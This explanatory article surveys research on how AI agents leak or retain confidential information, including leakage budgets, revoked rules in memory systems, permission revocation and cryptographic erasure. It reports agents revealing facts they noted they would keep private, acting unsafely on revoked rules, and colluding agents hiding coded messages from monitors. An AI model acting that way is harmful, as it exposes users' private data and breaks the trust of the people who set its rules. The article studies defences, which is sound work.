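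Recipients can also pool what they know. Against OCELOT, a single recipient trying to identify the secret succeeded 1.2% of the time, and eight working together succeeded 11.9% of the time. The rise is modest partly because all recipients share one budget.

OCELOT never exceeded its leakage budget in 22,585 runs, but this shows only that the code adds up the recorded leaks correctly, since the actual leak can be larger than the recorded one. When tested against stronger models than those Xie and Li used to set the recorded values, the recorded leak was at least as large as the actual leak in 92.1% of releases, below their target of 95%. Adding a safety margin and a second check raised this to 95.3%.

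The size of the budget also needs care, because the four-bit limit Xie and Li used to compare systems would let the customer above identify Birch with certainty. The budget also covers only one task at a time, so it would reset every week for a supplier that deals with Aster weekly. Unlike Wu and colleagues' method, it doesn't track what a recipient passes on.

### Plans, histories and outside knowledge

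Task-Graph Contextual Integrity requires the plan before work starts, and Wu and colleagues assume the plan doesn't change. Agents often change plans, for instance when a supplier runs out of stock. If the procurement agent then needs to ask the lawyers about another contract, the gate will block its message because the graph has no arrow to the lawyers' agent. Aster could stop and draw a new graph, but it would also have to reconsider items it had already released under the old one.

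The disclosure history includes only what passes through monitored channels. If the support agent can open a shared folder directly, or if someone in finance mentions the refund rule in a phone call, the software will underestimate what the recipient knows. Wu and colleagues also exclude messages with hidden codes, which two agents working for an attacker could exchange.

Outside knowledge is even harder to record. The judge's instructions tell it not to assume anything missing from the history. A supplier who has read speculation in a newsletter that Aster will buy Birch may need only one more hint to be convinced, but the software would treat that supplier like any other. OCELOT takes into account what an observer could infer by combining a release with public knowledge, but it has to start from an estimate of what the observer believed before the release, and by default it treats every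 possibility as equally likely.

An agent's ordinary wording can also reveal private details. In *Indistinguishable Agents*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a shopping agent in pairs of situations that differed only in the user's private details. In one situation, the user's pension fund had collapsed, and the agent told the shop's assistant that the customer had financial difficulties. An observer who saw only what the shop saw could tell which situation was real 78% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Even when a model that checked for disclosures found nothing wrong, the observer was right about 62% to 65% of the time.

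*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a specially trained attacker recovered full US social security numbers from the harmless-looking outputs of agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

All these defences sometimes refuse requests, and a refusal can reveal information. Suppose someone learns that three employees' bonuses total $15,000, then asks for the largest. If the database refuses only when the answer would reveal everyone's bonus, it will refuse only when the largest is $5,000. A refusal therefore shows that all three received $5,000.

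Language models make similar mistakes. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), some models repeated a list but left out the one item that matched their secret, which revealed it to the attacker. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) finds that models told to avoid a secret word write stories that lean towards or away from it. In the worst case, another model was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, when picking out the story whose writer had been told to avoid a given word.

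An agent can reveal private information through its actions as well as its words. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 1,383 browsing sessions in which an agent had written in its notes that it would keep a fact private. In 56.7% of them, the agent revealed the fact anyway. One agent noted that it would not tell a new website which subscription its user had, then opened the help page for that subscription.

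Training can reduce this kind of leak. He and colleagues rewarded an agent for completing its task while behaving the same whichever private details were true. On tasks that required talking to the shop's assistant, the observer's success fell from about 90% to 52%, and the agent completed more tasks. This training covers only the private details and observers that its designers thought to include.

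Database researchers have a stricter remedy for leaks through refusals, called simulatable auditing. The system decides whether to refuse using only the question and its earlier answers, which the person asking already has, without checking the true answer. The lecture slides *Query Auditing* explain that its refusals therefore provably leak nothing about the data. In the bonus example, it would refuse to name the largest bonus whatever the amount was.

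By the same rule, Aster's support agent would have to decline questions about price talks with every supplier, all year round.

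## When a label changes after the information has been copied

On 20 March, Aster's lawyers can change the label on the legal memo in seconds, but agents have been free to read it for weeks. Some may have saved notes on it, written other documents from those notes and acted on what they learned. Changing the memo's label doesn't affect any of this. Making the takeover price public four days earlier was much easier, because Aster only had to publish it once.

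As with government documents, a missed upgrade usually does more harm than a missed downgrade. If the support agent still withholds the price on 17 March, customers will probably complain, and Aster can correct the label with little lost but time. An agent that misses an upgrade may send privileged advice to a supplier without anyone noticing, and correcting the label afterwards won't undo the disclosure.

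*The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (Broberg, van Delft and Sands, 2015) distinguishes between relabeling the original information to release it and releasing a copy with a looser label while leaving the original alone. Copying is enough to release the price, because the support agent can quote the press release even if every older note about the deal stays secret. But copying can't restrict the memo, because a new copy with a tighter label would leave the old copies as open as before.

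A missed downgrade can still be dangerous if people need the information to protect themselves. If Aster hid a fault in its machines during an investigation, and the support agent kept withholding it after the recall, customers could get hurt. Making every label hard to loosen is therefore not a safe policy for Aster.

### Every item that needs a new label

Suppose the memo's advice is that a court probably won't enforce a penalty clause in Aster's standard supply contract. On 5 March the procurement agent reads the memo and saves a note about the clause. On 9 March it uses the note to write a checklist for negotiating with suppliers. On 12 March it emails a supplier that Aster will waive a late-delivery penalty because the clause is weak.

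| Date | Item | New label |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | The deal and the price, wherever they appear in the deal documents | Public |
| | The finance agent's summary | Public, except for the statement about layoffs |
| | Notes that other agents wrote from the summary | Public, except for anything about the layoffs |
| | The list of layoffs | No change |
| 20 March | The memo and any copies of it | Lawyers and a few executives |
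| | The procurement agent's note | The same as the memo |
| | The negotiating checklist | The same, unless someone removes the advice |
| | Search indexes, logs and backups that contain any of these | The same |
| | The email to the supplier | None that Aster can enforce |

On 16 March, Aster can safely overlook a note about the price, but releasing the finance agent's whole summary, including the layoffs, would be a serious mistake. Aster doesn't need to do anything about the procurement agent's $2 million spending limit, because its lifetime ends at 9:00.

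On 20 March, any item that Aster overlooks could expose the advice. The checklist may not mention the memo, so a search for the memo's title could miss it. Aster also has no list of holders to notify.

### Information that moved while the rules allowed it

Nobody broke a confidentiality rule when the procurement agent read the memo. Broberg and colleagues define security under changing rules by what each message adds to the recipient's knowledge:

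```
K_after − K_before ⊆ R_now
```

K is the set of possibilities the recipient can rule out, before and after the message. R_now is the set that the rules in force at that moment allow the recipient to rule out. An employee who remembers reading the memo on 19 March learns nothing new if someone sends it to them on 21 March, so the message passes this test.

Designers can choose whether to allow such repeated disclosures, which Broberg and colleagues call replaying flows. Allowing them makes less sense for agents than for people, because resending the memo to an agent that starts each session with an empty context gives it information it no longer had.

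Information can also travel through two permissions that were never in force at the same time. Suppose that on 23 March Aster lets the procurement agent share its negotiating checklist with a supplier. Aster never allowed the memo to go to suppliers, but the memo's advice can now reach one through the checklist. Broberg and colleagues call this a time-transitive flow.

Some time-transitive flows are useful. For example, a website can clean a user's text and then store only the clean version in a database. The checklist is different because the procurement agent didn't remove the advice before passing it on.

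### Memory systems that return revoked rules

Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid instead of deleting it, so that people can check later what the agent knew. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether agents still act on such facts in five systems: Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and cognee.

The test used nine scenarios, most of which pair a revoked company rule with its replacement. In one, the old rule lets a single reviewer approve a software release and the new rule forbids it. In each scenario, an agent searches its memory with an ordinary question about the subject, reads up to ten results and chooses between a safe and an unsafe action. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok-4, ran each scenario ten times on each system.

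In the main test, the researchers themselves marked the old rule as invalid. Graphiti returned both rules with its normal settings, and Mem0 did so when its built-in filter for expired memories was switched off. The table combines the results for these two systems, with 1,620 trials per row.

| Protection | Trials with an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction in the prompt to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
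| A check on the action the agent had chosen | 18.1% |
| A filter that removes revoked rules at retrieval | 0% |

The instruction to ignore outdated rules helped so little because the agents saw the text of each rule without its date or status, so they couldn't tell which rule was outdated. Both systems also ranked the revoked rule first in every scenario. Shen and colleagues suggest that old rules tend to use more absolute wording, which similarity search favours.

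More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash took the unsafe action most often, in 60.0% of trials, and Grok-4 Fast least often, in 15.0%, although both belong to the study's group of cheaper, faster models. Agents took the unsafe action in 12.9% of trials when their standing instructions explicitly forbade it, and in 81.0% when they did not. But the two sets of trials used different scenarios, some of which described actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting audit logs.

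Half of the 43.1% comes from Mem0 with its protective filter turned off, so the figure does not describe memory systems in general. With the filter on, Mem0 agents took no unsafe actions in the same test. But the filter can work only if someone has recorded the revocation. When Shen and colleagues supplied ordinary text saying that one rule had replaced another, Mem0, LangMem and cognee marked the old rule as revoked in none of the nine scenarios. Graphiti did so in four and Zep in six, but Zep doesn't show the mark to the application that reads the memory.

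### Why provenance doesn't catch an outdated rule

Software that checks where each memory came from may catch memory poisoning, in which an attacker's text enters the store. A revoked rule passes that check because it came from the company itself, with a genuine signature, an author who had the authority to write it, and a correct provenance record. Aster's memo passes too, since its author and origin are the same on 21 March as on 19 March. An agent therefore has to check separately whether a memory is still valid each time it reads it.

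Shen and colleagues built a guard that does this without changes to the memory system. It first withholds anything the system has marked as revoked. It then looks for pairs of remaining results that seem to contradict each other, such as two different numbers for the same subject, and withholds the older one. If it can't tell which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

The guard works as well as the filter where marks exist, as expected, since both read the same marks. Its results were mixed when the memory systems had to detect the change on their own. Each figure below is the number of unsafe actions in 810 trials.

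| Memory system | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, filter on | 5 | 0 |
| Mem0, filter off | 24 | 0 |
| Zep | 364 | 315 |
| Graphiti | 81 | 83 |
| cognee | 44 | 53 |

For Mem0, the first column gives results with the ordinary retrieval filter. The guard caught only 4 of the 14 revoked records in Zep, which splits one rule into several records and revokes only some of them. Across all the systems, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 facts that were still current. An earlier version of the guard treated results lower in the list as older. On one system, that version hid the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

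The search for contradictions wouldn't help Aster with the memo, because the lawyers didn't change its text and no newer memo contradicts it. The agent needs a mark to know that it may no longer use the memo.

### An agent can save the old rule again

A filter removes the revoked rule but not the conclusions agents have already drawn from it. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by saving an agent's unsafe decision to memory and then giving a related task to a new agent. When they stored the decision as an explicit record, the new agent acted unsafely in 71.6% of cases even with the retrieval filter on. The filter didn't remove the saved decision because it was a current record.

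Graphiti's ordinary process for adding memories kept only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as outdated. The new agent then acted unsafely in 7.5% of cases with the filter on. A company that deliberately keeps a journal of its agents' decisions is closer to the first case.

Asking another agent to review the decision helps little if it reads the same memory. Without a filter, a reviewer that received an independently worded question chose the unsafe action in 96.3% of the cases where the first agent had done so. The rate fell to 81.7% when the first agent didn't save its decision, so most of the agreement came from the revoked rule itself. When every agent read the memory through the filter from the start, none acted unsafely.

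### Permissions that depend on someone else's

Companies also revoke permissions, and some permissions depend on others. Suppose Aster lets the finance agent read the Birch files, and the finance agent lets the procurement agent read one of them. If Aster later revokes the finance agent's access, the procurement agent should lose access too, unless Aster had also given it permission directly. A list of who can read what before the revocation doesn't show whether Aster had given that direct permission.

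Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, work out what a system must remember to handle this correctly. They treat two histories, h and h′, as equivalent only if exactly the same later events would be valid after each:

```
ρ(h) = { z : h followed by z is valid }
h and h′ are equivalent when ρ(h) = ρ(h′)
```

Here z is any sequence of grants, revocations and uses. With N agents below the company, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) histories can produce the same chart of who can reach whom and still require different answers later. For ten agents, that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. A record that tells these histories apart needs only 45 bits, but a list of current permissions doesn't contain that record.

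Choi and colleagues built pairs of cases with the same current permissions and the same later revocation but opposite correct answers. Given the full history, GPT-5.6 answered both cases correctly in 30 of 32 pairs. Given a short extract of recorded events, it did so in none. The extract was identical for both cases in each pair, so no model could have answered both correctly from it, and the result is not evidence of poor reasoning.

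Models also made mistakes when they kept the record themselves. In another test, Qwen and Gemma models updated a memory as permissions changed, then answered 57 and 61 of 96 pairs correctly. With an exact ledger of who had granted what, they answered 94 and 88 correctly. The ledger was short enough to fit in the same memory, so lack of space does not explain the errors. Aster should keep its permission records in ordinary software rather than in an agent's notes.

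The researchers also put a gate outside the model to check each action against the true ledger. In two separate sets of 128 cases, agents attempted eight unauthorised actions. All eight went through when the system only gave advice, and none did when the gate could block them. The gate prevented harm but did not improve the agents' decisions.

### Finding what an agent wrote from a source

Aster's lawyers need a similar record for memories that shows which notes depend on the memo. Several systems trace such dependencies. For example, *PACMI* (2026) marks everything derived from an invalid memory and excludes those items from later searches.

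*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws every derived item before selecting which ones to rebuild. It then writes replacements from the remaining sources and checks each one. It puts a replacement into service only if everything the replacement relies on is already back in service. At Aster, it would remove the note and the checklist immediately, then rewrite the checklist without the lawyers' advice. This order suits an upgrade because agents can't use a dangerous item while the software prepares its replacement.

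Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-Mem, left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available after a source changed. Zhao and colleagues' method left none, but this follows from their assumption that the lineage record is complete. Rebuilding the affected items had limited success. On one benchmark, the software replaced 45.1% of the items it considered repairable after a correction and 22.4% after a deletion. On another, it replaced only 5.1% after a deletion, because most items couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source.

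The lineage record can contain everything the model saw when it wrote a memory, or only the sources that seem to have mattered. Ameur and colleagues call the first a sound rule and the second an attributed rule. If the procurement agent wrote its checklist with the memo and nine price lists in its context, the sound rule records all ten as sources. An attributed rule might record the three closest in meaning to the checklist and leave out the memo.

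An attributed record can be enough to correct mistakes. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested agents that had stored a conclusion based on a wrong fact. Correcting only the fact reduced the accuracy of later answers from 99.6% to 90.7%, because the agents kept retrieving the old conclusion. When a model recorded only the sources that materially supported each conclusion, the record covered about half of the derived memories but 95% to 100% of those that had become wrong.

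Software that looks for wrong conclusions is less suitable for protecting secrets. A checklist whose main conclusions come from elsewhere can still repeat a detail from the memo. That detail would still be correct after the memo's label is upgraded, so the software would not withdraw it.

*MemShift* (2026) similarly argues that when people withdraw consent, a system needs to know what a memory depends on. A record of what the agent read only approximates this. The sound rule errs on the side of including too much, so it will withdraw some notes that contain nothing from the memo. It will also miss anything that reached the model through a tool the record doesn't cover.

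### ClawMMU: checking sources when a memory is reused

Aster may not be able to find every derived note, since some could be in caches, search indexes or old backups. In *ClawMMU*, Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) propose checking a memory when an agent tries to use it, so nobody has to find it beforehand. They borrow the idea from hardware that checks a program's permissions each time the program uses computer memory.

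Each source has a revocation counter, which starts at zero and goes up by one whenever its owner revokes or corrects the source. When an agent writes a new memory, the software copies into its label the current counters of all the sources behind it, both direct and indirect. The memory is valid only if:

```
recorded counter of s = current counter of s,   for every source s
```

At Aster, the procurement agent's note and checklist would both record the memo's counter as 0. On 20 March the lawyers would raise the counter to 1. The next time an agent retrieved the checklist, the software would compare 0 with 1 and treat the checklist's label as invalid. Notes that don't depend on the memo would stay valid. The software keeps the current counters outside its saved checkpoints, so restoring last week's checkpoint wouldn't make the checklist valid again.

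The software checks the counters again before a tool call. If an agent is about to pay an account whose number came from a revoked invoice, the software blocks the payment. It also gives anything a model writes the lowest level of authority until the owner approves it, because hostile text in the context may have influenced the model.

Hu and colleagues have not yet built ClawMMU, so nobody knows how often it would interrupt useful work. The design protects integrity more than confidentiality, and they explicitly do not promise that readable content will stay secret. When a counter has changed, the software treats the memory as new content and gives it a fresh label, but this does not hide it. To use the counters for the memo, Aster would have to add a rule that keeps outdated items away from the model.

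### Linera: making derived memories unreadable

A check at reuse does not protect data from a thief who copies the disk and ignores the check. Encryption can protect it if the system destroys the right key. *A Semantic Hierarchy for Erasure Policies* (Del Tedesco, Hunt and Sands, 2011) defines erasure as a point after which no information flows from the data to an observer. Whether a system has erased something therefore depends on what the observer has seen. If a program scrambles a secret with a random key and then overwrites the key, it has erased the secret for someone who sees only the result, but not for someone who also saw the key.

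Ameur and colleagues apply this to agents' memories in a system called Linera. It encrypts each memory and makes the key for a derived memory depend on the keys of its sources:

```
key of a source         = F(S, tag)
key of a derived memory = H( keys of all its sources, F(S, tag) )
```

S is the system's secret state, each memory has its own random tag, and F and H are functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the inputs. To forget a source, Linera changes S so that it can still produce every key except the one for that source. S is a tree of secret numbers, with one branch leading to each tag, so Linera can remove the numbers along the forgotten tag's branch and calculate all the other keys from the numbers beside it.

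If Aster forgot the memo, Linera could no longer calculate the key for the procurement agent's note, and without that key it couldn't calculate the key for the checklist. The note and the checklist would become unreadable, including any encrypted copies in backups, without anyone having to find them. The lawyers still need the memo itself, so Aster would have to save a new copy for them before forgetting the old one.

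To test Linera, Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model write memories from the conversations. They then asked each system to forget the messages containing the secrets and gave an attacker all the stored files and current keys.

| Method | Secrets the attacker recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
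| A separate key for each memory | 67 |
| Linera with an attributed rule | 13 |
| Linera with the sound rule | 0 |

Separate keys made the original messages unreadable, but the model had already copied most of the secrets into summaries and facts that had their own keys. With the attributed rule, the attacker learned only the subject of each of the 13 secrets, for example that someone had a door code. If the secret were a medical appointment, even the subject could reveal too much.

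### How much else disappears

The sound rule also erases memories that contain nothing secret, because it erases everything the model wrote while the forgotten message was in view. If users forget a random fraction p of messages, a memory based on f messages survives only if all f of them survive. The probability of that is approximately:

```
(1 − p)^f
```

Suppose p, the chance that a given message is removed, is 1%. A memory based on 4 messages survives with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%, while one based on 100 messages survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent that writes new summaries from old ones easily reaches 100 messages per memory, because every source of an old summary also counts as a source of the new one.

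Ameur and colleagues compared a model that summarised whole sessions and could see earlier memories with one that extracted facts from four messages at a time. The answer scores measure how closely the agent's wording matched the correct answers, and they cover only questions whose evidence nobody had asked the agent to forget.

| | Session summaries | Four-message windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of messages behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
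| Derived memories erased by forgetting 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Derived memories erased by forgetting 10% | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| The same, after rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

With the average of 181.5 sources, the formula predicts a loss of about 84%, higher than the measured 73.0%. The average is misleading because some memories have far fewer sources and are much more likely to survive. When the researchers applied the formula to each memory's own number of sources, it predicted a loss of 77.2%.

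Small windows look better on every row, but they miss the broader patterns a model can notice across many conversations. They also led the model to copy secrets word for word slightly more often, 68 times out of 71, versus 60, so they are riskier in a system that doesn't track lineage. Rewriting lost memories from the surviving messages restored the answer scores in both cases. For session summaries, this took 19 minutes after forgetting 1% of messages.

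Existing products may need changes before Linera is practical. Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts, and in a test with 60 messages, forgetting the secrets left only 3 of 130 memories. The tests also used only small models. A larger model might copy secrets more or less often, but this wouldn't affect the guarantee, which depends only on what the model saw.

### Telling recipients about an erasure

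Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, for example when a company no longer needs the data, when the person withdraws the consent the company relied on, or when the company used the data unlawfully. The company may refuse for some reasons, such as needing the data to defend a legal claim.

Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a company that erases a person's data must also inform everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the company must tell them who those recipients were. If the company made the data public, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other companies processing the data that the person wants links to it and copies of it erased.

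These duties could cover Aster's list of layoffs. Suppose Aster has sent the list to an outside payroll company, then drops an employee from it and no longer needs the entry. Aster would have to erase the entry, including what its agents have stored in memory about that employee, and notify the payroll company. Neither article covers the takeover price or advice about a contract clause, because these aren't personal data. For these, Aster would need a contract that requires its suppliers to act on such notices.

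Companies often have trouble with much simpler erasures. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 data-protection authorities collected answers from 764 organisations. Many organisations left backups out of erasure requests by default without giving a reason, and one believed that emails didn't count. Some authorities also found organisations that struggled to identify all the data a request covered. Agents make this harder by writing new text about a person that nobody has catalogued.

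Ameur and colleagues argue that Linera would let a company show that no key exists for a forgotten message or anything derived from it. This would be stronger evidence than a receipt for a deleted database row, but it would not satisfy Article 19, because a recipient outside the system may hold a readable copy. To know whom to notify, Aster would have to log each disclosure when it happened.

### What no method can undo

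Aster can ask the supplier to delete the email about the penalty clause, but it can't check every place the supplier's agent may have saved it. The supplier's staff will also remember that Aster's lawyers doubt the clause. Encryption doesn't help, because the procurement agent sent the advice as readable text.

The procurement agent has also waived a penalty. Removing the checklist from memory won't reinstate the penalty, and the supplier may have planned its deliveries around the waiver. Lin and colleagues note that systems for restoring an agent's memory need a separate way to handle effects outside that memory, and Hu and colleagues list actions taken before a revocation as an open problem. Aster would have to review what its agents did between 5 and 20 March and decide case by case whether to renegotiate.

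Forgetting one source doesn't remove a fact that another source contains. If a supplier's lawyer has separately written to Aster that the penalty clause is unenforceable, an agent can still learn this from the letter after Linera has erased the memo. Ameur and colleagues state this limit in their proof, which assumes that the sources are independent. The proof also doesn't cover anything the model learned in training.

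Sometimes Aster can make a leaked secret worthless instead of trying to retrieve it, for example by changing a leaked password or door code. It can also rewrite the weak penalty clause in future contracts, but the advice would still apply to the contracts it has already signed.
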